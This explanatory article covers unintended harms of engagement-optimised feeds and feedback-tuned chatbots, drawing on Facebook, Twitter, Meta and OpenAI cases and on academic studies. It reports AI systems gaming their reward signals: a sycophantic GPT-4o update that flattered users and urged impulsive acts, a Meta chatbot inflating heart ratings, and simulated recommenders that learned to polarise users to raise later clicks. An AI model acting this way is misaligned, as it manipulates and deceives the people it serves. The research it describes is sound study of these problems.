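# Harms from engagement optimisation and personalised feedback that nobody intended

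## Engagement optimisation, and what it means to harm without intent

Engagement optimisation means choosing content, design or replies to raise predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The best-known examples are the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, but shops and music services use similar methods, and some chatbot makers now train their products on the same kind of signal. In a feed, software called a recommendation system selects and orders what each user sees.

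A company that runs such a system usually has larger aims, such as earning advertising revenue, keeping users content enough to come back, and perhaps serving some civic purpose. These aims are little help when software has to pick the next post for one person, because nobody can trace a single post's effect on next year's revenue or on that person's happiness. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) gives this as the reason the industry relies on engagement, which companies can measure for every post in the feed. Engagement is therefore a proxy for the larger aims.

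Some kind of ranking is hard to avoid. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced a ranked feed, its users were missing 70% of posts. But *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, reviews research that ties ranking for engagement to compulsive use, low-quality information, lower user satisfaction and political polarisation. Unlike the harms of fraud or propaganda, these can occur without anyone intending them.

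### How a recommendation system builds a feed

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so the system first gathers a smaller set of candidates. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules, and a fast, rough procedure cuts the rest to a few hundred that might interest the user. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the company's published description of the code, X's "For You" feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and posts from the wider network.

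Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It bases these estimates mostly on how similar people reacted to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos. The system then combines the estimates for each candidate into one score, giving some reactions more weight than others, and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. Finally, it adjusts the order, for example to stop one prolific poster from filling the screen.

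As a user scrolls, the app records what they do, including which posts they pass over, and engineers use these records to retrain the recommendation model. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, describe the standard method, in which engineers compare the model's predictions with what users actually did and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They repeat this regularly because tastes change and new content keeps arriving. But users mostly react to what the system has just shown them, so part of what the model learns about a person results from its own earlier recommendations. Designers try to counter this by including some items for which the model has no strong prediction.

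Nobody has to decide what kind of post should do well. Around 2010, Facebook's engineers still made some of these decisions, in a hand-written formula that favoured close contacts, recent items and the types of content they expected to be more engaging, such as photos over text. xAI, by contrast, reports in a description copied on HackerNoon that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and uses a model to infer relevance from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan their expertise goes into the design of the apps, and very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking.

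The predictions are also not very accurate for any one person. Users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems are far more accurate in the aggregate, which Narayanan sees as the source of both their power and their danger. A slight tilt towards one kind of post across millions of feeds changes what a whole public sees.

### How companies choose between versions

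Engineers keep changing these systems, and they run A/B tests to decide whether a change is an improvement. The company randomly assigns users to the existing version (A) or the changed one (B), waits days or weeks, and compares what the two groups did. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference afterwards can be attributed to the change. Facebook adopted this practice early. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, approved the like button in 2008 only after a test showed that it made people more likely to interact with one another's posts, according to The Day's *Facebook keeps researching its own harms*.

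An A/B test is a sound way to learn whether a change raised the metric a company chose, but it does not show effects the company did not measure. Suppose version B happens to show more posts that start arguments. Comments rise by 3%, and the team releases B to everyone. Nobody on the team wanted arguments, and they may not have read any. If the team does this a hundred times, always keeping the version with the higher number, the product can drift far in a direction nobody chose. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which gives the people best placed to notice the drift little reason to look for it.

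Longer tests catch some of these mistakes. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a team that read the result after two weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Teams cannot wait that long for most decisions, and Narayanan points to a kind of harm that even a longer test would not reveal. The method relies on the assumption that what happens to one group does not affect the other. If a ranking change degrades political debate, it affects users in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference.

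Sometimes a test does expose the conflict, and the company still chooses the metric. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers, and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to be bad. Its first attempt at demoting the bad posts reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they also opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version.

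### Tuning a chatbot on its users' ratings

A company can tune a chatbot in much the same way, with replies in place of posts. Engineers collect users' reactions to past replies, train a second model to predict which replies people will like, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, taking inspiration from recommendation systems. Their signal was the heart emoji, which users attached to about one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. In a live A/B test, the most heavily tuned version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness, as scored by a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. Its tone became bubblier. It also began to end conversations for no reason, which nobody at Meta wanted, and the share of replies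 containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have received one.

Flattery is harder to spot than a stray farewell, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. Four employees told the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Some of the staff who test each model by hand said that it felt off. OpenAI followed the A/B test results and completed the release on 25 April. The model was markedly sycophantic, meaning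 that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### Who might have an intent

Intending a result means acting in order to bring it about, which is different from knowing, or being able to foresee, that it will follow. With a feed or a chatbot, three parties might have intentions: the designers who build and adjust the system, the company that decides what to release and why, and the trained system itself.

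Designers can have different purposes from their company, and a company can have several at once. In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a measure that gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. Zuckerberg's stated aim was to strengthen ties between friends and family and to improve users' well-being. Internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal for *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that the company was also worried, less publicly, that people were commenting and posting less. So it intended to increase engagement as well as well-being, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone there wanted the angrier platform that Facebook's own researchers went on to describe. OpenAI's position is similarly mixed. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it disclaims any goal of holding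 people's attention, and adds that it tracks whether they return each day, week or month.

Whether a trained system can intend anything depends on the definition of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition that requires no human-like mind, under which a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. A model that only estimates how likely a user is to comment would seem not to meet that definition. The answer is less clear for a system trained by reinforcement learning, which searches for the way of choosing items that earns the most engagement, because making users more predictable could raise its score. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, expects that criminal intent on the part of an AI system would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prove in court.

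In 2018 the online publisher BuzzFeed posted a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If a foreign propaganda office had written the same list to set Americans against one another, it would have judged the list by the hostility it produced, and would have tried something nastier if readers had merely been amused. Facebook's ranking, by contrast, favoured the post because it drew comments and shares, and would have favoured a cake recipe that drew as many. Moehring and colleagues observe that comments are an ambiguous signal, since people comment both on what they like and on what they dislike. A reader caught up in the quarrel might not have been able to tell whether anyone had intended to cause it.

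Intended and unintended harm often mix in practice. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, expressly because of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. The party chose its attacks deliberately, but the people who built the ranking system that gave those attacks more reach had a different aim.

### Three sources of unintended harm

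Unintended harm can come from a system's objective, when the signal it maximises differs from what people value on reflection. It can also come from a personal feedback loop, in which a system adapts to one user's reactions and gradually changes that user. Knott and colleagues compare this to a slightly misaligned steering wheel, which will eventually take a car off a straight road. Harm can come from rapid spread too, when sharing carries an item to a large audience before anyone has checked it. A Facebook data scientist warned in 2019 that harmful content could "go viral, often before we can catch it".

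Lerman (2026) makes a similar division in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, though her third mechanism covers all collective effects, including polarisation. She describes the resulting mismatch as "functional, not intended", meaning that the systems work as their builders designed them to and the problem is what they optimise.

### Knowledge and fault without intent

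A company can cause harm without intending to and still know about it and be at fault. Facebook's 2018 change shows how that knowledge can come after launch. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire on so complex a platform. That may well be true of the launch. By that summer, however, many users were telling Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that travel through long chains of resharing. A year later Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, took a set of fixes to Zuckerberg. Facebook had already made one of them for civic and health content. According to her memo, he was open to testing it more widely, but the company would not launch it if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the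 interactions measure. Even if ignorance excuses the launch, it cannot excuse Facebook's decision two years later to leave things mostly as they were.

Zuckerberg had also described the general problem publicly, in a 2018 note. He wrote that as a post approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "people will engage with it more on average", even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Szymielewicz and Głowacka (2023), in *Fixing Recommender Systems*, treat this as evidence that executives understood the pattern and chose engagement anyway because it was the most profitable option. This reading is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg also proposed showing such posts to fewer people. Moehring and colleagues object to his calling the pattern "natural". They argue that it is partly the platform's own work, because creators adapt their posts to whatever the ranking rewards.

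Fault does not require that anyone knew the particular harm was happening. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and its published guidance for the model discouraged the behaviour. But the checks that a new version must pass before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

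## When the measured signal differs from what people value

The score that decides a post's place in a feed can be written as a formula, where the actions are likes, comments, shares and so on:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

xAI describes X's final score as a weighted combination of this kind. The formula can also count negative reactions, such as the chance that a user will click "not interested". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an earlier formula that Twitter published gave such feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they disliked.

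Suppose a user is about to see two posts. In post A, a friend describes recovering from an operation, and post B mocks cyclists. The last column of this invented example shows how the user would rate each post out of five if asked.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2 |

If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95, so the user sees the jibe first. If comments had the same weight as likes, the posts would tie at 0.11, and any higher weight on comments would put B ahead. More accurate predictions would not help, because the predictions in this example are already exactly right and the formula has no term for what the user thinks a post is worth.

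### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once the authorities rely on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In a feed, the measured signal can diverge from what people value even if nobody changes their behaviour. People comment on a friend's wedding or a cousin's new job, so comments may be a fair sign, across a whole network, that a post matters to someone. But a ranking system picks the highest-scoring posts from hundreds of candidates, and posts with exceptionally many comments often get them for another reason, such as making people furious. The more strongly the system selects for comments, the more of these posts reach the top. Quick reactions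 have an advantage because, as Lerman argues, they are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, and so easier to predict. The signal becomes less reliable still once publishers and politicians learn what the system rewards and write accordingly.

Goodhart's law is only a rule of thumb. It does not predict how far a proxy will drift from what people value, or when it will stay close enough to be useful. Predicting that requires some explanation of why people keep using things they do not value.

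### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how the measured signal can differ from what people value. The paper compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from the eating alone.

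Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self then reacts first to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The user's welfare is defined as the reflective self's benefit alone.

The average item is worth v to the reflective self while it remains interested, and the time spent on the item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, a property the authors call "moreishness". A session therefore begins with a part the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. It continues for another p/(1 − p) items because the impulsive self carries on after the reflective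 self has had enough. The expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness (p) lengthens the session (T) and reduces the user's gain (S). Take W = 1, v = 1.6 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness, the user views five items and gains 3. At p = 0.5, the user views six items and gains 2. At p = 0.75, the user views eight items and gains nothing. Above that, the reflective self foresees a net loss and stops opening the app. The company would see usage climb steadily as p rose, then collapse.

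It could also have reached eight items by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With q = 0.875 and no moreishness, sessions again last eight items, but the user gains 4.8. An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between the two cases.

The company in this model aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that what they do shows what they want, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem.

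Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. If no content is very moreish and it all has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. Many real cases probably lie in between. Where the more moreish content is also somewhat more enjoyable on reflection, engagement and welfare rise together up to a point and then diverge.

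The model holds people's tastes fixed, although what people see may change their tastes, and it leaves out effects on anyone but the user. It also cannot show where any real feed lies, which requires asking users about the posts they were shown.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that might only mean that people choose to follow emotional accounts. To separate the effect of the ranking from that choice, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each participant and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants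 then rated all the tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of responses.

Participants judged the writers of the ranked tweets to be angrier than those of the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. (The standard deviation describes how much the chronological feeds varied between participants.) Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 11.6% of the ranked tweets, compared with 8.5% of the chronological ones. Participants also felt angrier themselves with the ranked tweets, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

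Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall they preferred the ranked tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So the ranking that kept people there longer also picked political tweets they liked less, which is consistent with the model's account of moreish content. Still, the small overall preference for the ranked feed suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want.

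These effects are modest, and most tweets in both sets expressed no hostility. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they had to consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence. Over time, people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and writers learn what it promotes, so it affects even a chronological feed. Longer experiments are needed to find out whether the momentary feelings last.

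### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to try to find a better signal. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN at the time that the company was "slightly overvaluing" the time people spent and undervaluing their interactions with one another. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how Facebook built the replacement. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the first version took just over a month to build.

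Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. It could then reduce the total where the relationship was weaker, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words, whether it was an insult or a message of sympathy.

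Facebook drew on some research to set the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also examined experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. But Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that this research looked quite limited, because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook used research about the feedback people valued giving and receiving to decide what they would read.

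Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that part of the formula dated from 2017, when Facebook began treating emoji reactions, including "angry", as each worth five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed the post had made a greater emotional impression.

By the company's own measures, the change worked for a while. The fall in comments slowed and more people used Facebook each day. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. The reports differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note that Metz cites, time on the News Feed rose. By early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that optimising for the new metric no longer increased the number of sessions.

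In November 2018, a Facebook researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. After checking 13 other popular publishers and sites, the researcher found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Spanish political parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but ultimately "you use what works".

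Some of this evidence is weak. Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook (BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, fell by 13% in the first half of 2018), and a link between angry comments and clicks does not show that the new weights caused either. Facebook's tests of undoing part of the change are more convincing. When it reduced the boost for civic and health posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, false content spread less.

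A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the metric was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken account of likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had complained more narrowly that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) responded for the company to the newspaper's whole series of articles. He accused it of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some of the researchers' ideas would have had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits, but he did not discuss the 2018 change.

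Facebook later moved towards its researchers' view. In 2020 it planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 1.5 points to zero. Staff had first asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

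### Asking users what they value

A company can also put users' own judgements into the formula. Meta, Facebook's parent company, asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. Suppose the system in the example at the start of this section predicts the user's mark out of five, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to the score. Post A overtakes post B once that weight exceeds 0.35. With a smaller weight, post B stays on top, so a company can truthfully report that it uses surveys even if they change little. Meta has more than 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed. Its published list starts with the models it tends to use most, and the "worth your time" prediction comes after those for clicks, shares and viewing time.

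Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based entirely on such judgements. From the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated, they kept the ten the participant most wanted to see. Compared with those ranked highest by Twitter, these tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility. Facebook's retreat over "bad for the world" posts suggests that a company might not keep such a feed.

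Companies also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable guide. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but moreish. Companies can also learn from design changes. If many people leave when an app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there, because people who still want to stay will carry on. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the company has a reason to trust engagement less for gossip.

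### How stated preferences can mislead

People's answers are also an imperfect guide. In the simulated feed, nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents. The feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's ranking in how it left readers feeling about either side.

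Earlier research on Facebook suggested that people favour their own group more on impulse than on reflection, since ranking by stated preference reduced their exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because people may endorse it on reflection. They also point out that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's ranking. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

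Survey answers also depend on the question. Facebook's survey of 69,000 people, which measured stated preferences, helped justify the 2018 weights. Someone who calls a post "worth your time" may mean that they enjoyed it, or only that they feel they ought to read such posts. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who do not.

### Signals beyond one user's taste

Even a perfect survey of readers would not measure harm to other people. A quality signal instead measures the item or its source, such as the item's accuracy or the publisher's reputation. Eight days after Facebook unveiled the "meaningful social interactions" change, Mosseri (2018) announced a quality signal in *News Feed FYI*. The feed would favour news from publications that users rated as trustworthy.

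Milli and colleagues tested another quality signal, the absence of political hostility, and used it only to break ties. Ties were common because participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see a tweet, and the original simulation broke them at random. When the researchers favoured the tied tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility than Twitter's ranking did, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. This is encouraging, but re-sorting twenty tweets cannot show whether people would keep using such a feed.

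Quality signals are difficult to get right because somebody has to define quality. A system that demotes angry posts will demote a justified complaint about a dangerous employer along with abuse, and a survey of trust may favour publications that are already well known. Goodhart's law also applies, since a dishonest publisher can learn to write politely to avoid being demoted.

Bridging-based ranking leaves more of the judgement to users. It favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose a post mocking the opposition pleases 90% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing ones, while a report on hospital waiting times pleases 40% and 35%. A system that ranks by the average of the two rates puts the mocking post first (46% against 37.5%), but one that multiplies them puts the hospital report first (0.14 against 0.018). X applies the same principle in Community Notes, which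 attaches a user-written note to a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that the note is helpful.

Bridging could reduce the hostility that remained in the simulated feed. Readers didn't mind seeing attacks on the other side, but the people attacked would presumably have rated those tweets badly. To test this, researchers would need both sides to rate the same tweets, but participants in the Twitter audit each rated their own feeds.

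The method works only for divides that the system can detect, and people who belong to neither main camp may have little influence on the result. It can also penalise accurate content. If a party's supporters do not approve of an accurate report of its corruption, the report would rank below a pet video that both camps like.

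## How recommendation systems and their users change each other

People acquire tastes partly from what they see, and on many platforms a recommendation system chooses most of what they see. Yet clicks and surveys are both treated as measurements of tastes that already exist. When the system's choices change what a user wants, the change is called a preference shift. The feedback loop between system and user can also narrow a feed without changing the user's tastes.

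### One user and two topics

In each round of the loop, the user reacts to a selection of posts, and the system bases the next selection on that reaction. The reaction need not be deliberate. If the system counts viewing time, someone who lingers over a video out of curiosity has reacted to it. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from optimising mainly for clicks to optimising for viewing time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations, which may both be true: optimising for clicks rewarded misleading titles, and viewing time brought in more advertising.

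Suppose a user clicks on 12% of the cooking posts they see and 10% of the football posts. The system starts with an even split, then divides each new feed in proportion to the clicks in the round before. Out of the first 100 posts, the user clicks on six about cooking and five about football, so cooking gets 6/11 of the next feed, or about 55%. Each round multiplies the ratio of cooking to football by 12/10, so after n rounds:

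cooking : football = 1.2ⁿ : 1

After ten rounds the ratio is about 6.2 to 1, so the feed is 86% cooking and 14% football. The user still likes football almost as much as cooking. The feed has lost variety, and the user now clicks on 11.7% of posts, up from 11%.

A longer memory slows this down. If the system counted every click since the start, cooking would fill only 63% of the feed after ten rounds. Real systems predict click rates instead of tallying clicks, and they mix in some unfamiliar posts, so the example doesn't show how fast a real feed narrows.

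In a second hypothetical case, the user's tastes follow exposure. This user prefers football at first, but the system starts with a feed that is 60% cooking because people with similar histories liked cooking. After each round, the user's click rate rises by half a percentage point for the topic that filled more of the feed and falls by half a point for the other.

| Round | Cooking's share of the feed | Click rate, cooking | Click rate, football |
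|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 11% | 11% |
| 6 | 60% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| 11 | 94% | 15% | 7% |

The feed correctly moves towards football at first, but the surplus of cooking posts is changing the user's taste, and from the fourth round the user prefers cooking. Anyone examining the later rounds would conclude that this person had little interest in football. The click totals would not reveal the mistake, because cooking posts got more clicks in every round, even the first, when they did so only because the feed showed more of them. An analyst could adjust for this by dividing clicks by posts shown, but the first 100 posts yield about six clicks on cooking and five on football, far too few to establish a preference.

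The change may be welcome, since people often discover lasting interests by accident. But the later clicks are not evidence that the company gave this user what they originally wanted.

### When changing the user pays

Both of these loops can arise in a system that optimises only for the next click. Some designers instead use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations. Such a system can increase engagement by making its users easier to predict or to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes lead to more engagement than others, either because there is more content to satisfy them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

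Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post they see annoys them, which raises their click rate on later left-wing posts by two percentage points. A system that maximises only the next click shows 30 left-wing posts and can expect 12 clicks. A system that plans ahead can do better by opening with a right-wing post, which loses 0.3 of an expected click but adds 0.02 for each of the 29 left-wing posts that follow, or 0.58 in total. The best plan opens with seven or eight right-wing posts and yields about 13.1 clicks.

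Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning algorithm would find a plan like this on its own. They began with a causal diagram that, in its simplest form, has arrows from each recommendation to the record of the user's behaviour, and from that record to the reward, such as a click. The diagram also needs a variable for the user's opinions, because two people with the same record can think differently. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

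A recommendation can change the user's opinions, which change later clicks, so the system has a second route to its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this route user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

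In their simulation, the system recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. The most left-wing, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two types. Drawing on research into real social media users, the authors assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan. They trained the system by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each choice will eventually bring in each situation.

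With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing posts, although users seldom clicked on them. For the rest of the session it mostly recommended left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the system had no way to polarise, got what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with kinds of user absent from its training.

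A much cruder strategy earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever source had done best. A company would therefore have lost little by avoiding the tampering, yet the algorithm arrived at it each time the authors retrained it. (Whether to call this manipulation, when nobody designed it, depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent.)

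### Incentives that appear by accident

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a system only on the user's immediate response, so that it gains nothing from influencing later ones, does not always prevent such influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data, for example by altering its users. The paper calls an incentive to cause this shift "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

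In one test, a program repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current score but takes a whole point off the next one. A program trained only on its current score should defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often began to cooperate, giving up points now to score higher later. The researchers had not changed the scoring, but learners that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the method compared them, so it copied them.

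The next experiment simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles came back less often. Population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks. It also made users' interests change more, and made both their interests and the mix of users change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The additional drift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a weak system might pass a safety check that a stronger version would fail.

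A/B testing also selects whatever has done best over a period, so a company could in principle end up favouring models that change their users, even if it trained each model only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but they note that the problem can arise wherever training relies on human feedback, as it does for many chatbots.

One attempted remedy moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change it caused would benefit another learner. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

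### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies forecast preference shifts before they release a new system. A company would first train a model on users' past feeds and choices to predict how their tastes develop, then use it to simulate what the new system would do to them. To judge the result, the company needs a benchmark. The authors suggest two: the tastes a user had at the beginning, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. For each benchmark, the company asks how much a person with those tastes would have valued the items that the user ended up choosing. It can then train the system on the sum:

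score = engagement + a × (value under initial tastes) + b × (value under random-feed tastes)

The authors tested this on simulated users, with equal weight on all three terms.

| System | Engagement | Value under initial tastes | Value under random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

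Without the penalty, the planning system got the most engagement by drawing users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Their new choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system moved people in the same direction, though not as far. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but it left the planning system with less engagement than the short-sighted one, and few companies would accept it willingly.

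The benchmarks are also debatable. Someone who comes to love opera through a good recommendation has moved away from their initial tastes, and a random feed might never have led them to it. The authors accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related difficulty with systems that rely on a fixed model of the user. If someone became interested in politics for their own reasons, such a system would keep showing them very little political content.

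In all these simulations, the researchers decided how users would respond. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, made people with certain tastes choose more predictably, so the planning system could do better by steering users towards those tastes. The results show that an algorithm can find and exploit such an opportunity where one exists, which matters because Facebook, among others, has begun to use reinforcement learning in its systems. But simulations cannot show that real people respond the same way, or that a commercial system would detect the opportunity in much noisier data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

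### Narrowing on TikTok

Research on real platforms mostly addresses two claims about what people see. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a filter bubble, in which recommendations resemble what the user has already watched, from a rabbit hole, in which the recommendations also become more extreme over time. The European Commission has raised concerns about rabbit holes on TikTok.

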